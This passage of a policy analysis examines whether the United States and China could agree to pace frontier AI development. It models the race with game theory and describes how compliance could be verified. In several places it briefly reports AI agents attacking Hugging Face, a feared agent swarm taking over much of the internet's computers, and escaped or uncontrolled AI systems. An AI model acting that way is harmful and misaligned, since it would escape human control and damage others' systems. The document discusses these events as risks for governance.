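Researchers can share a lot without asking the White House. American export controls generally don't cover published research, and the British government gives away Inspect, its software for running AI evaluations. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese researchers became the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety research in 2017. A company can also publish an analysis of its own incident, but it may need a licence from the Commerce Department to give a Chinese company unpublished technical help.

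CAISI could probably discuss unclassified test procedures with Chinese counterparts under Commerce's authority. Its officials would be wise to get written White House approval first, because another congressional committee could ask who allowed the meetings. That approval would not guarantee the programme's survival, but CAISI would be even more vulnerable without it.

The White House would have to clear anything that draws on secrets from several agencies, such as software flaws known only to American intelligence or classified questions about biological weapons. Joint tests of an unreleased American model would need the company's consent and, in practice, the president's backing.

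Even the president's approval may not be enough to share tests that involve nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment someone creates it, and tightly limits sharing it with other countries. A test of whether a model can help design a warhead may contain such information, so Bessent could not simply give it to He Lifeng. The containment checklist has no secrets in it, so CAISI could publish it for Chinese laboratories to use, even if the two presidents had no agreement.

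## Agreements to limit or slow AI development

Unlike a containment checklist, an agreement to slow AI development could make a laboratory fall behind its competitors. Trump has called any outcome other than winning the AI race "not acceptable", according to the Los Angeles Times. Each government would gain most by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. A mistake would also be hard to undo. Washington could stop sending warnings the same day China stopped answering the incident channel, but if China broke a slowdown agreement after a year, American companies could not recover the year they had lost.

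### A race with two players

In a simple game that illustrates the problem, each government chooses to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and represent how much each country values each outcome.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 5 |
| US races | US 5, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country that races gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races too. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

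Governments deal with each other again and again, which can change the result. Suppose each side holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races for good. Let w be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. Holding back is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1−w) in total. Racing is worth 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1−w). Holding back pays at least as well if

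w ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5

Restraint can last if both governments care about the next round at least half as much as about this one. That isn't very demanding when rounds are short, and a round lasts only as long as it takes to notice that the other side is racing and respond. If noticing takes two rounds instead of one, they have to care about the next round about 71% as much as this one. Governments also care less about the next round if they doubt the agreement will last, so one that thought the deal would probably collapse before then would race now.

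All this assumes that a government can still catch up after the other side cheats. It may not be able to if AI systems begin to build their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes the central question as whether full self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or have only gradual effects.

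If a short lead is decisive, the side that races alone gets a payoff of 5 in every round because its rival can never punish it. Racing then beats holding back, however much weight a government gives the future. If a government sees a 25 per cent chance that a short lead is decisive, the weight needed to make holding back worthwhile rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At 50 per cent it reaches 1, and no government cares about the future that much.

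The belief that AI will rapidly improve itself can wreck an agreement even if it is false, and the evidence for it is thin so far. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's own measurements show faster progress with its recent models, but that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Many of the strongest supporters of a slowdown want one because they expect rapid self-improvement, which would also make a slowdown hardest to agree on.

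### When racing is disastrous for both

The payoffs change if a race by either country ends with AI systems that nobody controls. Suppose a country that races gets −5 whatever the other does, and a country that holds back while the other races gets −6 because it suffers the same disaster with weaker defences.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 3, China 3 | US −6, China −5 |
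| US races | US −5, China −6 | US −5, China −5 |

Neither government now wants to race if the other holds back. But a government that expects the other to race will race too, since −5 is slightly better than −6. The problem has become one of trust, though with these numbers a little is enough. Holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same.

The more a government fears its rival, the more trust it needs. If it thinks falling behind would be terrible in itself, it might replace −6 with −13, and it would then need a chance of at least one in two.

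The two governments may also disagree about which table describes their situation. Chinese leaders seem to think that runaway self-improvement is a long way off, as Kyle Chan argues, so they may believe something like the first table applies, while worried Americans believe the second does. China would then race, and the Americans would race because they expected China to. General talk about AI risks could help each government find out what the other believes, even though it can sound empty.

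In an article on the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argued that pacing requires "mutual self-interest" rather than mutual trust. Self-interest does greatly reduce the trust that the second game requires, but some is still necessary.

The Institute for Law & AI makes a related case against racing, using the analogy of a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. It concludes that if American and Chinese developers are now about even, they should race less, not more. This is good advice if both countries can stop racing, but a government that stops alone may still suffer the consequences of losing.

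### What the proposals would limit

"Pacing" can mean anything from a few weeks' delay to a worldwide halt. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by AI workers, made the most modest request. It asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which would give governments the option to slow down without committing them to do so. The Institute for Progress later counted more than 1,300 signatures.

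Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in September. Three months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had asked for mandatory tests of powerful models and government power to block dangerous releases, much as regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He changed his mind because he thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computers.

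Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

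Amodei did not want companies to stop training models, but he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. His proposal involves China only in its last and vaguest step. He told CBS that the long-term aim with China would be a "speed limit on the rate of AI progress" but that it would probably be very difficult, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

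On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks. These are middle estimates from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule applies to every small improvement in an AI model. If they are roughly right, a waiting period alone would gain far less time than Amodei's year or two.

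Lifland thinks it will take many years to make very advanced AI safe, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If Beijing insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

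The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional approach to slowing AI development. Governments would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety work or to useful applications of existing AI. The institute says AI could still improve much faster than it does today under this approach. One of its 23 recommendations is for Washington to use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress. Others would tighten chip controls on China to extend the American lead.

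A conditional agreement might be easier for the two governments to sign, because people who doubt that AI will ever reach the threshold would expect its limits never to apply. The dispute would then be over the threshold and who decides that a company has crossed it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published the most drastic proposal in November 2025. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Smaller training runs would need permission if they exceeded a hundredth of that limit. Governments would move most advanced chips into monitored data centres and ban research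 that could make the limits useless. People could keep using today's models.

MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The treaty would also have to last until someone worked out how to build superintelligence safely, which may take decades. But it addresses the danger its supporters describe more directly than the milder plans do, because if even one uncontrolled system could be fatal, a 90-day wait would only postpone that danger.

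### Washington and Beijing respond

Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026).

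David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, told Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slower pace and that nobody could check its compliance. The first claim is hard to confirm. China's foreign ministry responded sharply to Amodei's September essay, warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The ministry was objecting to how Amodei treated China, and it didn't say whether Beijing would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries.

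Amodei wanted Washington to keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory to try to hold China back while asking for its cooperation.

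Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules work on its own companies. This condition might be more useful because American legislation could meet it without any concession to China, although Beijing might then set another.

### Would an American slowdown hand China the lead?

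Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, argues that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* also quotes her as saying that China wins whenever America makes itself slower and more afraid to experiment.

The risk of losing the lead to China is a strong argument against a long American pause. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers have been seven months behind since 2023. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their pace, a seven-month lead would be gone in 14 months, and a four-month lead in eight. Amodei accepts that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

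The risk of China catching up is a much weaker argument against short delays. A six-week delay would use up only part of America's lead, and China might not catch up as fast as simple arithmetic suggests, because part of its progress comes from learning what American companies have already done. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that a model's quality depends mostly on the compute used to train it, and America has far more compute. But the essay also predicts that China will do best at applying AI, so a lead in models would not decide the race by itself.

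The argument also doesn't apply if both countries slow down. Its supporters usually reply that China would cheat, and much then depends on whether anyone could detect the cheating.

### Chips that China may buy or rent

America's lead in compute could give it something to bargain with. The US government has offered China some chips and recently made others harder to use.

After Trump agreed in December 2025 to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a January rule put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips and required them to pass through the United States for testing. Reuters reported that by May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. None of the chips had arrived. Beijing had told its companies to pause their orders and use Chinese chips instead, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*.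 The Washington Times reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick also testified that Chinese policy was an obstacle. In November, Bessent still saw few orders.

A licence that China hardly uses gives it little reason to slow down. Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A 2023 rule stopped companies from exporting advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but it did not clearly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

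The rule that Commerce released on 16 November 2026 aims to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit also applies to linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by renting 700 chips in each of several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

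The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. On 23 November Commerce also put Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia on its export control list.

The remote-access rule could be useful in a bargain with China. Officials will review licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could approve more when China cooperated and fewer when it didn't. The rule's legal footing is less certain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had earlier advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales. A company that lost business might challenge the rule in court.

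Rhodium Group estimated how much compute the United States would have for each unit available to Chinese companies under two policies. Under a transactional policy, Washington would let Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. Under a strict policy, it would withdraw the H200 licences and enforce its controls on smuggling and renting.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China makes few chips | 2030, if China makes many |
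|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

China's own chip production matters about as much as American policy. If it succeeds, the ratio would be 5 in 2030 even under strict controls, the same as under a transactional policy if Chinese production fails. American bargaining power over compute may therefore be greatest in the next few years.

### The threat to throttle China's compute

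Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development (Salib 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). They sum up the exchange as "trade throttling for pacing". China would agree to a mutual slowdown, they argue, because the alternative would be a race with much less compute.

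Suppose that, in the first of the two games, throttling takes 3 points off whatever China gets by racing. China would then get 2 from racing alone and −2 if both countries raced, so it would do better to hold back whatever the United States did. But the United States would still get 5 by racing alone and only 3 by holding back, so it would race and leave China in the second place that China refuses to accept. A deal would therefore also have to stop the United States from racing, in a way that Beijing could believe.

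Beijing would also have to believe the threat, and it has seen Washington hold back before. In August 2025, the risk analysis firm RANE (2025) described a freeze on new export controls and compared it to Trump's first term, when the Commerce Department delayed restrictions on Huawei to protect a trade deal. However, Washington did issue the November rule just before the Shenzhen summit. China can also threaten to restrict rare earths, which American companies need for missiles and drones, and it supplies many data centre components.

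American officials have ruled out exchanging chips for safety cooperation, and there is a good case for keeping the two separate. If Washington offered chips for safety, China could withhold even a warning about an escaped AI agent until it got a better offer. The chips would also help Chinese companies build the powerful models the agreement was supposed to slow. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends a "dual-track strategy" in which the United States competes hard while cooperating on shared dangers. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic claims that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this lead would help its efforts to talk with Chinese experts about safety.

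Keeping export controls out of safety talks seems right for warnings and test methods, which benefit both countries without concessions. It works less well for agreements to slow AI development. An export control that Washington will never lift may slow China down, but it gives China no reason to agree to anything.

Other critics think the controls destroy the trust that an agreement needs. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, makes a version of this argument in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He accepts that the controls may be sound but warns that putting them first leaves less political room for cooperation. He would start with what both countries stand to lose. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further, arguing that Washington's winner-takes-all thinking raises the risk of conflict,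 possibly over Taiwan.

Chinese resentment of US chip controls hindered the 2024 talks but did not stop the 2026 summits, so the controls evidently don't rule out dialogue. They may well, however, keep China from believing an American promise to restrain its own AI development, and an agreement to slow development depends on that trust far more than a hotline does.

Only the president can offer China chips in exchange for limits on AI development. Commerce issues the chip licences, while Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiates AI safety. The White House had to bring the two together for the November rule, which Commerce said in its announcement had been written and directed by the Treasury and the National Security Council. Congress can forbid chip sales, but it can't offer Xi a chip licence in return for a cap on training. The chip bills now in the defence act would reduce what the president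 can offer.

Trump would need a settled aim to offer China chips in exchange for slowing AI development, and Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* doubts that he has one. It accuses the administration of selling access to technology to the highest bidder. If the administration has already given up its best chips for tariff revenue, it can't also offer them in return for a slowdown.

### The unequal missile ceilings of 1972

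The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an arms limit even though their forces differed. The SALT I agreement on offensive weapons, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, froze each country's missile launchers for five years at the number it already had or was building.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 740 |
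| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each country could increase its submarine missiles, to as many as 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, if it retired an equal number of older missiles.

Nixon accepted 648 fewer launchers than the Soviet Union because the launcher count left out most of America's strengths. The United States had about three times as many long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. It also led in developing missiles that could carry several warheads and aim them at different targets. The United States had no plans to build more launchers during the five-year freeze, while the Soviet Union was adding them quickly, so the freeze restrained the Soviet Union more.

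The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries kept adding them. From 1972 to 1979, the number on long-range forces rose from roughly 5,700 to about 9,200 for the United States and from roughly 2,500 to about 5,000 for the Soviet Union. The American advantage in multiple warheads didn't last, because Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more of them. This worried American officials for much of the next decade. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder about what multiple warheads would lead to.

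A cap on the compute used to train a single model could fail in the same way. Companies would look for better training methods, improve finished models in smaller steps, or run millions of copies of existing models. MIRI proposes banning certain kinds of research to address this problem, which shows how intrusive a thorough agreement would have to be.

Chinese officials may not find American–Soviet nuclear coordination an attractive example. When Mark Beall, who writes about AI and national security, mentioned it to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," Beall recalls in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

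SALT I suggests how two unequal countries might choose a limit. A freeze, or an equal delay such as a shared 90-day waiting period, would leave China about as far behind as it is now. An equal ceiling on compute would let China catch up while American companies waited at the ceiling. Washington will prefer the freeze and Beijing the ceiling. The inequality in SALT I was easier to accept because the 1972 agreement expired after five years and both sides had promised to negotiate a fuller one. A freeze on AI could likewise be limited to a year, so that China would accept second place only for that time, but Trump would have to tell Xi what China could expect afterward.

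## How an agreement could be verified

Xi could hardly accept second place for a year without evidence that American companies were holding back too, and Trump would need the same evidence about China. Trump's adviser David Sacks thinks neither can get it. He told Fox News in September 2026 that AI differs from the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press. He had sounded more hopeful in May, when he called talks with China worthwhile but expected limited results, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

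A lack of trust is the usual reason to verify an agreement, so his claim depends on whether verification is possible. Whether it is possible depends on what the two countries promise to do.

### How big a training run is

Suppose they ban any training run of 5 × 10^26 operations or more, which is about 25 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. An Nvidia H100 chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, roughly 40 per cent of its peak. The run would therefore take

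5 × 10^26 ÷ 4 × 10^14 = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds.

To finish in a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, a company would need about 145,000 chips. Each chip draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the total is about 200 megawatts, roughly what 165,000 American homes use on average.

A site like that is hard to hide. It needs a large substation and rows of outdoor cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity turns into heat. Construction usually takes a year or more, so a satellite can find the site long before the run begins. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones.

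| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 5 × 10^25 | 14,500 | 20 MW |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 7,200 | 10 MW |
| 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 290 | 0.4 MW |

The hardware for a training run slightly larger than GPT-4's would fit in a building that satellites might miss, and the hardware for a run at MIRI's limit would fit in an ordinary office block.

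A company could also split the big training run among twenty sites of 10 megawatts each. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips must keep exchanging results, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as a precaution, that developers will learn to do it with little loss.

Post-training is even harder to detect. After the main run, developers improve a model by having it attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Much of this work is generating answers, which separate groups of machines can do and which looks much like serving customers. A post-training run of 5 × 10^25 operations would occupy a tenth of the chips in a 200-megawatt data centre that openly runs a chatbot, without any visible change from outside.

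Better methods will also reduce the power that training runs need. The Institute for Progress says training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year. If so, a model that takes 200 megawatts to train today would take about 2 megawatts in two years. A fixed limit would soon allow models that the two governments had meant to prevent. They could keep lowering the limit, but compliance would become harder to verify as the runs got smaller.

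### Satellites, power meters and chip counts

Satellites can find a large data centre and estimate its power use, but they can't show what it computes. A government could also hide one underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. It also notes that hiding a data centre requires more contractors and staff, any of whom might reveal it.

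A power meter inside the data centre can help distinguish large training runs from serving customers. Training makes thousands of chips start and stop together, which produces sharp peaks in power use, while serving customers uses power more evenly. A cheater could smooth out the peaks by running useless calculations between them, though this would waste electricity. The Institute for Progress calls it an open question whether meters would still work against somebody trying to fool them.

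Counting chips could reveal undeclared computing capacity. The supply of new chips depends on very few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could record every AI chip at the factory and later check whether a random sample is at the data centres where the chips are supposed to be. If one chip in a hundred is missing, a sample of 300 will include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300), however large the data centre is.

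The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 per cent of the total. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without tracing them to a company. Even if those chips were half as good as an H100, they could carry out three of the large runs at once. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as limits on compute are lowered, verification would fail first at finding hidden chips.

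The United States could test verification methods while enforcing its own export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspections as established and video tours, in which an auditor directs the camera, as nearly established. Audits of the computing power that cloud companies rent out are still new. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would let officials practice verification without Beijing's consent, but they would not cover chips that China makes itself. To verify those, American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

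### Devices on the chips and beside them

Chips could help verify compliance. Many already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could keep a signed record of every program the chip runs, which would give inspectors the most direct view of its use.

The record is only as reliable as the chip's security, and hardware companies have had mixed success in securing chips. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in security features of this type made by Intel and AMD. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The two governments also distrust each other's chips. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied.

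Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers from both countries could inspect them and attach them to existing machines. Network taps would copy a sample of the data that passes between chips, and sensors would measure power or heat. Inspectors would compare the results with what the company says it ran. But taps are of little use if the traffic is encrypted and inspectors don't have the key. Sensors are imprecise, so a company could hide work within their margin of error. If the margin is 10 per cent, a company running a data centre of 145,000 chips could hide the use of 14,500, enough for 5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

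Taps that record all traffic would require new designs for the hardware that connects the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler alternative: recording traffic only where the data centre connects to the outside world. Inspectors would still have to work out from the raw recordings whether the company had followed the rules.

Engineers have begun to build such systems on a small scale. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also reports that a start-up called Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with a system that a government-funded team is trying to fool, and that the failures are to be published. One rack holds a few dozen chips, so both projects are far smaller than a real training run.

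### Records that inspectors can rerun

Inspectors could also check a company's account of how it trained a model. During training, the company would regularly save a copy of the model, along with the data and code, and give inspectors a hash of each. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does, so the company could not swap the records later without inspectors being able to tell. Inspectors would then pick a few stretches of the training at random, repeat them on computers they trust, and see whether they get nearly the same result.

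Inspectors can expose a company that lies about its training data or the size of a run by rerunning work it has declared. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might forge records of a run that never happened, so inspectors would need further tests for fakes. Inspectors also cannot rerun work that the company never declared, so they would have to account for all the chips as well.

A secure computing environment, like the one proposed for joint safety tests, could protect the company's model during these checks. In Baker and colleagues' version, the Americans would supply and guard a room of computers for checking a Chinese model, and the Chinese would control what leaves the room, so that little more than a yes-or-no answer gets out. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. Nobody has yet built such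 a room for two rival governments.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Ordinary inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count chips, check seals and look for hidden rooms, but they can't tell by looking whether a chip is training a model or answering customers' queries. A company can also change what it runs after they leave.

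People who work on a secret project know what it is for and could report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 95 per cent. With 30 carefully chosen people, it falls to 26 per cent. The real chance in China may be lower in both cases, because a shared fear of prosecution for spying would keep people quiet.

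Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that a whistleblower doesn't stand out by asking for one. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes among the quickest methods to introduce, but can't say how well they would work. AI may also weaken both methods by reducing the number of people a project needs.

Staff might also be the best source of information about research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check bans on certain kinds of research. MIRI wants such bans alongside its proposed cap on compute. Governments would have to monitor what researchers work on, and an important idea can fit on one page, so Sacks's scepticism seems most justified here.

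### What governments could check today

Baker and colleagues judge a whole verification system by its weakest part, because a cheater needs only one way around the rules. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared data centres but only 20 per cent at hidden ones, a cheater would build a hidden one.

Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement, including these:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
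|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sacks is therefore about right if he means that detailed limits on AI development can't be verified yet, but probably wrong if he means they never can be. The five years of serious effort needed to make them verifiable have barely begun. The Institute for Progress says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification technology. Even a large programme started in January 2027 might not finish before 2032, long after Trump leaves office, whereas Amodei fears dangerous swarms of AI agents within months.

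Governments in a hurry would have to use cruder rules. It is easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is running only permitted work, because no training can happen without power. The institute warns that without better verification, "pacing" could in practice become a pause. That would make an early agreement much more burdensome for both countries than its supporters intend.

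### How much detection is enough

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation to deter them. Let G be what a government gains by cheating successfully, L what it loses if it is caught, and p the chance of being caught. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − p)G − pL.

A country can expect to gain from cheating when p, the chance of detection, is below G/(G + L). If the gain (G) and the loss (L) are equal, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations to deter cheating. If the loss is four times the gain, they have to catch more than one in five. If the gain is nine times the loss, as it might be when a short lead in AI is decisive, they have to catch more than nine in ten.

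Several weak checks on the same activity can catch more violations together than any one of them would alone. Two independent checks that catch 30 and 40 per cent of violations would together catch 58 per cent. But governments must also be willing to act on what they find. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty five years later. If a president responds to only half of the violations that inspectors find, a 60 per cent chance of detection deters no better than a 30 per cent chance would if every detected violation drew a response.

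False alarms limit how strict a test can be. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest data centres would produce about three false accusations in a round of 300. The agreement would need steps between a flag and a penalty, such as a request for an explanation and then a closer inspection.

### Two nuclear precedents

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. By the mid-1980s the Senate had still not approved the treaty, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. They relied on distant seismometers, and the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations. But the rock under the main Soviet test site carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same force.

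Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to let their scientists settle the question with a Joint Verification Experiment, two years after private American seismologists had set up stations near the Soviet site. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada. On 14 September, Americans measured a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans' preferred method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortened showed the force of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismometers, so the teams used both methods and could compare them. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

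The INF Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists and watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. They could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Once they named a site, the host country had nine hours to take them there.

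Inspectors also watched the gates of one missile factory in each country for thirteen years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile. Part of it closely resembled part of a banned missile, so the Americans used a large X-ray machine to check what came out. Harack and colleagues say new ways of checking missiles helped make the treaty possible.

Physics made much of nuclear arms control easier to verify than limits on software would be. A nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and the treaty limited a single number. A missile is large, comes from a factory with few gates, and is gone once it is cut up. A trained model can fit on a portable drive, and its owner can copy it in minutes, so deleting one copy in front of inspectors doesn't show that no others remain.

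AI models are like nuclear warheads in that an inspector who examines either too closely learns its secrets. The INF Treaty avoided that problem by letting each side remove the warheads before it destroyed the missiles. A company can, however, give inspectors the hash of a model without revealing the model, which is not possible with a warhead.

The 1988 experiment also casts doubt on the contrast Sacks draws with the Cold War. For years, American officials had said much the same about Soviet tests as he says about Chinese AI. They changed their minds after new measurements, which Soviet cooperation made possible.

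### What needs the president and what engineers can start now

American intelligence agencies may be the first to learn about a hidden Chinese data centre, and they would probably be the main means of checking compliance with any agreement made before verification technology is ready. The Institute for Progress wants the White House to issue a classified memorandum ordering them to give Chinese AI a higher priority. If the agencies found a violation, the president would have to decide how much secret evidence to show Beijing, as with incident warnings.

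China would also want to inspect American data centres. These belong to private companies and may handle work for banks, hospitals and the armed forces. The president can agree to admit Chinese inspectors but can't simply order every owner to let them in. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1998, when it passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that law, officials can seek a search warrant if the owner of a chemical plant refuses an international inspection, and the president can block an inspection that threatens national security. An AI agreement would probably need a similar law.

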